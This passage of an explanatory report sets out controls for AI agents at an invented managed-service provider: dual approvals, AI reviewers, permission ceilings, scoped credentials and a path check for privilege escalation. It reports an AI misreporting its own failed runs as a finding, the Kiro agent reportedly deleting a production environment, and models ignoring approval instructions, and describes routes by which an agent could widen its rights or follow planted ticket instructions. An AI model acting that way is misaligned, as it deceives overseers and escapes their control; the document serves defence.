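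Recent models still make mistakes in professional work and don't always recognise them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how, in an earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit set so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The invented mail agent could make a similar mistake if it failed to retrieve Dunmore Vets' sign-in records and reported that nobody there uses the old method. An approver built on the same model might well accept that finding.

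The evidence on self-preference applies less directly here than the evidence on shared mistakes, because an approver judges one request and doesn't choose between its own work and someone else's. It is still a good reason not to let the model that wrote a request also approve it, even under a different account. The chain rule doesn't prevent this, since two agents can run on the same model and answer to different people. The provider needs a separate rule that the approving agent must run on a different model from the agent that wrote the request.

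### An AI reviewer that can object but not approve

For cross-tenant actions, the invented provider should let an AI reviewer object to a request but not act as one of the two approvers. The reviewer can then add a check without replacing a person. Someone outside the request's chain should write the reviewer's instructions, and the reviewer should treat nothing in the request as an instruction.

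Approvers who see the AI's verdict before they decide may rely on it, as the students in Skitka's experiments relied on their automated aid. The provider can avoid this by running the AI review after both people have approved, during the 15-minute delay before the first wave. An objection would stop the executor until both approvers had read it and decided again. At five requests a week, a reviewer that wrongly objected to one in ten would interrupt the approvers about once every two weeks.

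The AI reviewer should answer specific questions, such as whether the instruction covers all 38 tenants and whether any mailbox lacks sign-in records. This resembles the separate comparisons that reduced bias in Yang and colleagues' study, but nobody has shown that it helps with approvals.

The provider can also use an AI to review routine changes that would otherwise run without any approval. Even a mediocre reviewer might catch something that would otherwise be missed, though the review adds a short delay and some false alarms.

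Planted test requests can show whether the AI adds anything to the two human approvers. In the earlier example, the engineer and the manager missed the same six of 40 tests. An AI that caught four of those six would be well worth keeping, even if it missed many of the faults that the people found. If it missed all six, it would add nothing on the 40 tests, however well it scored on the rest.

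## Keeping an agent from widening its own permissions

A provider that stops an agent from approving its own requests can still lose control of it if the agent has permission to act without making one. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers their spending, failed in one region after an engineer used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions, according to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report. Amazon published a reply the day after the newspaper's report.

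| | Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose a drastic way to make a change | A misconfigured role, not AI |
| Permissions | Kiro had the engineer's | The engineer's role was broader than expected |
| Second approval | Not required, though it normally would be | Peer review is now mandatory for production access |
| Extent | A 13-hour outage | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
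| Other incidents | At least one more | "Entirely false" that a second event affected AWS |

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment, so Kiro's part in the outage is still disputed. The argument continued after later incidents. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it.

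Both accounts of the December outage focus on the engineer's permissions. Amazon argues that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. That is true when a role has too many rights, but an agent can also choose a step that the engineer had not considered.

Amazon also says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, presumably from the engineer using it, whose approval wouldn't count under the chain rule. The new peer review could provide the missing approval, although The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers an agent's access.

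### How an agent gets more rights than it should have

Permission escalation means that an agent gains rights beyond those it was given. Nobody has suggested that Kiro did this. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro already had all of its operator's permissions from the start. An agent can also end up with such broad permissions in several other ways.

| Route | How it might arise at the invented provider | Main defence |
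|---|---|---|
| Inherited role | The agent works under a technician's account | An account of its own |
| Right to grant rights | The agent adds new staff to groups | A fixed ceiling |
| Editable approval rules | The agent can edit the file that holds the five-tenant limit | Settings it can't write |
| Exempt account | The agent can instruct a tool that skips approval | Very few exemptions |
| Delegation | The agent creates a sub-agent with wider access | Delegation that only narrows |

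The provider needs limits that hold whatever the agent tries to do, because telling the agent to stay within its permissions is not enough. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found that three models instructed to seek approval before dangerous actions still permitted 78% of the dangerous operations put to them.

### A separate account with a fixed ceiling

Giving the agent its own account makes its actions traceable and means it starts with no rights. R. Osei, the technician, can change mail settings for all 60 clients, but the agent only has to read settings and sign-in records and submit requests. Its account therefore needs no right to change anything in a client's tenant.

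A separate account doesn't show who the agent is working for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, examined the design of Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In that design, every call can be traced to the agent's role, but nothing in the call identifies the person who initiated it, so the provider has to record that itself.

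Rights also tend to accumulate, because administrators add them to get a job done and forget to remove them. A ceiling limits the damage. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes one that sets the most an account can ever do. The ceiling grants nothing, so the account can do only what appears in both its ordinary permissions and the ceiling. For the mail agent, that might look like this:

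```
granted     read settings, read sign-in records, submit requests,
            add staff to the mail-team group, change mail settings

ceiling     read settings, read sign-in records, submit requests,
            add staff to the mail-team group, update tickets

can do      read settings, read sign-in records, submit requests,
            add staff to the mail-team group
```

Somebody has granted the agent the right to change mail settings, perhaps by mistake, but the agent's permission ceiling doesn't include that right. The ceiling allows the agent to update tickets, but nobody has granted it the right to do so.

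A ceiling on an agent's permissions is useless if the agent can raise it or create another account without one. In an AWS example, an administrator named María lets her colleague Zhang create user accounts. AWS rejects any user he tries to create without the company's ceiling attached, and he can't edit or remove any ceiling, including his own. An agent that creates accounts needs the same restrictions.

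Some permissions bypass a ceiling. On AWS, a resource such as a stored password can have its own access list. If the list names a user in the same AWS account, that user can read the password even if the ceiling doesn't mention it. An explicit denial in the ceiling does block access, so the provider should write one for everything the agent must never access, such as the approval rules, the list of approvers and the executor's credentials.

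### Credentials for one tenant and one task

The executor needs permission to change clients' systems, but not all of them at once or for long. Once two people have approved the mail change, a separate component, the issuer, could give the executor a credential that lets it change one setting in one tenant for 30 minutes.

The mail change runs in three waves, from one Tuesday to the next. A single credential covering all 38 tenants for those seven days would give 6,384 tenant-hours of access. Thirty-eight separate credentials lasting 30 minutes each would give 19 tenant-hours, or 0.3% as much. A thief who copied one of them could change one setting at one client for half an hour. In the ConnectWise attack, the intruders had a supplier's credential that they could try at client after client.

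AWS supports part of this with session policies, which further limit a temporary sign-in. The sign-in then has a right only if the account's permissions, the ceiling and the session policy all include it. The provider would need an equivalent for its clients' mail systems. Where a system offers only broad roles, the executor would have to enforce the narrower limits itself.

Surapani and colleagues note that credentials expire at a set time, not when the task ends. If a credential lasts 30 minutes and the service manager cancels the change after five, the executor can still use the credential for another 25. The issuer should therefore be able to cancel credentials, and the executor should confirm before each change that the approval still stands.

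The issuer can reach all 60 tenants, which makes it the most valuable target at the provider. It should be a small program that only issues credentials and that no agent can instruct. It should also check the two approvers' signatures itself rather than rely on the executor to check them. Someone who took over the executor then still could not get a credential for a tenant that nobody had approved.

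### Delegation that can only narrow

An agent that creates sub-agents shouldn't be able to give them more rights than it has. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe an experimental system from Amazon that enforces this limit. A person writes the first set of rights, called the root grant, and no agent can grant rights to itself. When an agent asks to create a sub-agent, L3M compares the requested rights with the parent's own. If the request exceeds them, L3M refuses it rather than trimming it to fit.

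L3M limits model calls in the same way. A parent agent lends its sub-agent some of its own allowance of calls, and L3M refuses a loan larger than what remains. If a person retires the parent, this also retires its sub-agents.

The researchers wrote L3M in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that a new sub-agent's rights never exceed its parent's. The proofs cover individual checks, but for the system as a whole the researchers offer an argument rather than a proof. The proofs also stop applying where a person later grants extra rights, which can undo the protection.

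An agent that follows planted instructions can still do anything its grant allows, so narrowing helps a provider little if the root grant covers 60 clients. L3M also has an optional right to run commands with no sandbox. An agent with that right could reach the record of its own permissions, with only a review prompt in the way, and could then cancel the limits on its other rights.

Surapani and colleagues compared three designs, including Bedrock Agents and a common OAuth-based arrangement, and found that none of them narrows permissions when one agent calls another. On Bedrock, an agent calls another with the permissions of its role, rather than a reduced share of what the user delegated. Until that changes, the invented provider's simplest course is to give sub-agents read access to named tenants only and send every change through the executor.

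### Settings the agent can't write

An agent can also change what it can do by changing its own set-up, for example by installing a plug-in, connecting to a new tool or rewriting its instructions. Surapani and colleagues point out that the provider is then running a different agent from the one it approved. They suggest tying the agent's credentials to a digest of its configuration, including its model, instructions and list of tools, so that any change invalidates the credentials until somebody approves the new version. This resembles the action digest, but is applied to the agent itself.

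L3M is more permissive. Its agents may write new tools, but each tool runs with only the rights its author already holds. Rights and shared instructions are stored where the agent can't write, and only a person can publish a change to the shared instructions. An agent can therefore improve without gaining new rights, but this depends on software that can reliably confine whatever the agent writes.

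A provider without such software should set the mail agent's tools and instructions in advance and review every change to them. The agent must also be unable to edit the approval rule, the approver list, its own ceiling, the executor's code or the logs.

Sometimes an agent does need more rights, for instance when the provider starts using it for a new kind of ticket, and it may ask for them. The provider's rule already requires two approvals for any request that would grant new rights, and the approvers can give the new right an end date.

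### When one person can rewrite the approval rules

If the service manager raised the limit for sign-in settings from five tenants to 50, the mail change to 38 tenants would need only one approval, which the service manager could give. The same problem arises if someone can add approvers, lower the number of approvals required or switch the rule off. Changing the approval rules should therefore take at least as many approvals as the actions they cover.

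Stripe lets an administrator require approval for creating, updating or deleting an approval rule, and for inviting another administrator. Unless the first setting is on, an administrator acting alone can edit or delete Stripe's default rules for agents. The second matters because a company can name all its administrators as reviewers, which makes each new administrator an approver. Stripe's instructions don't list switching a rule off among the actions that can require approval, so a company should test whether an administrator can do that alone.

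In Intune, a second administrator must approve each new approval policy and any edit to an existing one, according to Plentics' *Intune Multi Admin Approval*, a guide from a company that sells management software to service providers. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies CM0111* treats protecting these policies as a separate security measure.

AWS describes its approval teams as "self-protecting". Once a team is active, an administrator needs its approval to change its members or threshold, or to delete it. The weakness is in the setup, when one administrator picks the first members and sets the first threshold. That administrator could choose compliant colleagues, and later changes to the team would then need those colleagues' approval.

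Kraken's *Policies, approvals, and governance* explains that a customer of the cryptocurrency exchange can lock its approval policy. Even the account owner then needs independent approval to change or unlock it. Paxos, a digital-asset company, requires approval to edit an approval policy or turn one off. However, its approvals cover only actions taken in its web dashboard, and an agent would normally send actions through software instead.

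| Product | Does changing the rules need approval? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Only if an administrator turns this on | Whether anyone has turned it on |
| Intune | Yes, from a second administrator | Who can delete a policy |
| AWS | Yes, from the team itself | Who chose the first team |
| Kraken | Yes, once the policy is locked | Whether anyone has locked it |
| Paxos | Yes, in the dashboard | What software can do without approval |

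Microsoft requires a different administrator to approve even a global administrator's changes. But Reinhard (2026), in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune*, warns that a global administrator, the most powerful role in a Microsoft tenant, can create another administrator account and make it an approver. One person could then control both accounts and approve their own changes. No agent should have the global administrator role, and the provider's staff shouldn't use it for everyday work.

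### Intune's deadlock and the way out

Protecting the rules can also lock everyone out. In the Intune deadlock, nobody can give approvers the role they need, because assigning it requires approval.

Microsoft's workaround is to delete the policy that protects role changes, wait three to five minutes, assign the role and restore the policy. It is unclear from the instructions whether a second administrator has to approve the deletion. Without that approval, one administrator could remove the protection alone.

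If one person can delete the policy that requires two people to approve role changes, anyone with access to that person's account could delete the policy, appoint an approver and restore the policy. If a second person has to approve the deletion, one stolen account isn't enough, but deleting the policy can't resolve a lockout when nobody is left to approve policy changes. In both cases, once the policy is deleted, a single administrator can change roles until somebody recreates it.

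AWS customers whose approval team has too few active members have to contact AWS support. This is slower and makes the customer dependent on AWS, but no one inside the customer's organisation can use it alone to remove the protection. Every approval system needs a way to recover from lost approvers, and a provider should know who can use it.

The provider can check whether one administrator can delete an Intune approval policy alone by trying it in a test tenant. Intune has a separate permission for deleting these policies, so the provider can limit it to two or three people and never give it to an agent. The provider should also alert every approver when somebody deletes a policy. It can easily avoid the deadlock by following Microsoft's advice to set up all the other policies and check the approvers' roles before protecting role changes.

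### Applications that skip approval

A company can exclude an application from Intune's approval rules if a second administrator consents. Microsoft presents this as an option for when administrators can't update the application's code right away. Intune records each added or removed exclusion in its audit log. The exclusion covers only what the application does under its own sign-in, so a person who makes the same change still needs approval.

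These safeguards are sensible within one tenant, but exclusions add up across many. Plentics makes management software that service providers use for many clients. It explains how to exclude such software from approval rules, because the software stops working properly when the rules block it. Plentics has an obvious interest in customers doing this, but the problem it describes is real. If 38 clients each exclude the same tool, each client's administrators have approved one exception, but the provider has a single application that can change protected settings for all 38 without anyone's approval.

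If the mail agent can give instructions to a tool that is excluded from approval, the agent's changes skip approval too, even if the agent has no exclusion of its own. The provider should keep the agent's application separate from its patching and management tools, and shouldn't let the agent instruct any tool that skips approval.

The provider's executor may be the one application worth excluding from Intune's approvals, because it already checks for two approvals before it acts. Without the exclusion, a change to 38 tenants that use Intune's approvals would need another 38 approvals inside Intune. But a client that agrees to the exclusion gives up its own check and has to trust the provider's, so the provider should explain the trade-off and let the client refuse.

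### Drawing who can grant what to whom

An agent may be able to use the rights it has been given to gain others. In AWS's example, María lets Zhang create users. Zhang has no access to stored files, but he can create a user who does, so AWS concludes that María "effectively trusts Zhang with access" to the files. To find such indirect routes, a provider can map its accounts, groups, roles, keys and settings, drawing an arrow from one to another wherever the first can control the second. It then follows the arrows from the agent.

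```
reachable = the agent

repeat until nothing new appears:
    for everything in reachable, add whatever it can
        sign in as, or reset the password of
        grant rights to, or add members to
        edit, or give instructions to
        supply members or settings to
    skip any step that needs two approvals
        from people who are not in reachable

the check fails if reachable includes
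    an approver's account, key or role
    the approver list or the approval rules
    the executor, the issuer or their credentials
    the agent's own ceiling
```

The check skips steps that need two approvals because the agent can't take them alone. Requiring two approvals to change the approval rules therefore removes an arrow from the map.

At the invented provider, the check finds one path by which the agent can make someone a mail approver. The agent handles tickets for new staff, so it can add people to the mail-team group. The approval system takes its mail approvers from that group, because somebody wanted new engineers to become approvers automatically.

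```
BEFORE
mail agent -> mail-team group -> approver list          FAIL
mail agent -> sub-agent (reads sign-in records)         ok
mail agent -> request -> [two approvals] -> executor    ok

AFTER
mail agent -> mail-team group                           ok
mail agent -> sub-agent (reads sign-in records)         ok
mail agent -> request -> [two approvals] -> executor    ok
any change -> [two approvals] -> approver list          ok
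```

Each arrow made sense to the person who set it up, but together they let the agent create approvers. The agent could do this without any bad intent, for example while handling a ticket to add a temporary contractor to the mail team. The contractor could then approve changes to 38 clients, although nobody had decided to allow that. The chain rule wouldn't exclude the contractor, because the contractor had no part in the request.

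It is better to separate the approver list from the group than just to take away the agent's right to edit the group, because a person or another tool might have the same right. The approval system gets its own list of named approvers, and changing that list takes two approvals. New engineers no longer become approvers automatically, so the provider spends a few minutes adding each new approver. When the provider runs the check again, it finds no path through which the agent could change the approvers or the rules.

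The provider should repeat the check from Osei's account, because anyone who can both instruct the agent and appoint approvers could get a request through alone. It should also run the check whenever somebody changes a role, group or exclusion, and every few months regardless. The map won't show passwords saved in shared documents or flaws in the software. A provider with 60 clients also needs to export the map from its systems automatically, since a hand-drawn one would soon be out of date.

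### Questions the map can't answer

Some risks don't involve a path to an approver. Surapani and colleagues list eight questions to ask before putting an agent to work, and recommend answering each with evidence such as a log or a test result. Five of the questions directly concern an agent's permissions.

| Question | Evidence the provider could show |
|---|---|
| Can a reviewer read what a sub-agent may do, and is it less than its parent may do? | The two sets of rights side by side |
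| If the agent has read untrusted text, does a later change face an extra check? | A test with a planted instruction in a support ticket |
| Does cancelling a task stop calls already under way? | A test in which an approver cancels during the first wave |
| Does any permission depend on the agent being truthful about its purpose? | The approval rule, which counts tenants and ignores the agent's explanation |
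| Could two permitted tools together disclose more than the task needs? | A list of tools that read client data and tools that send data out |

The other three questions are whether the provider can trace each action to a named person, whether approvers can understand what they are approving, and whether somebody can contest an action afterwards. Surapani and colleagues believe that most deployments would struggle with the questions about truthfulness and combined tools. They base this on published research and documentation, and did not audit any deployments.

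The question about combined tools is harder for a provider. If the mail agent gains the right to update tickets, it can both read every client's sign-in records and write to every client. It could then tell Brook Freight in a reply that Alder Dental still uses a weak sign-in method. Both rights would pass the path check because neither leads to an approver. None of the three designs that Surapani and colleagues compared limits such combinations.

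The provider can split the work between two agents, so that the one that reads clients' records can't write to clients. Eisenach and colleagues describe a similar split for untrusted web pages, in which an isolated agent reads the page and can pass on only "yes", "no" or "unclear". The ticket agent could ask whether a particular client still uses the old method and get one of those three words back. Restricting the answers this way greatly reduces what could leak, though an answer can still be wrong.
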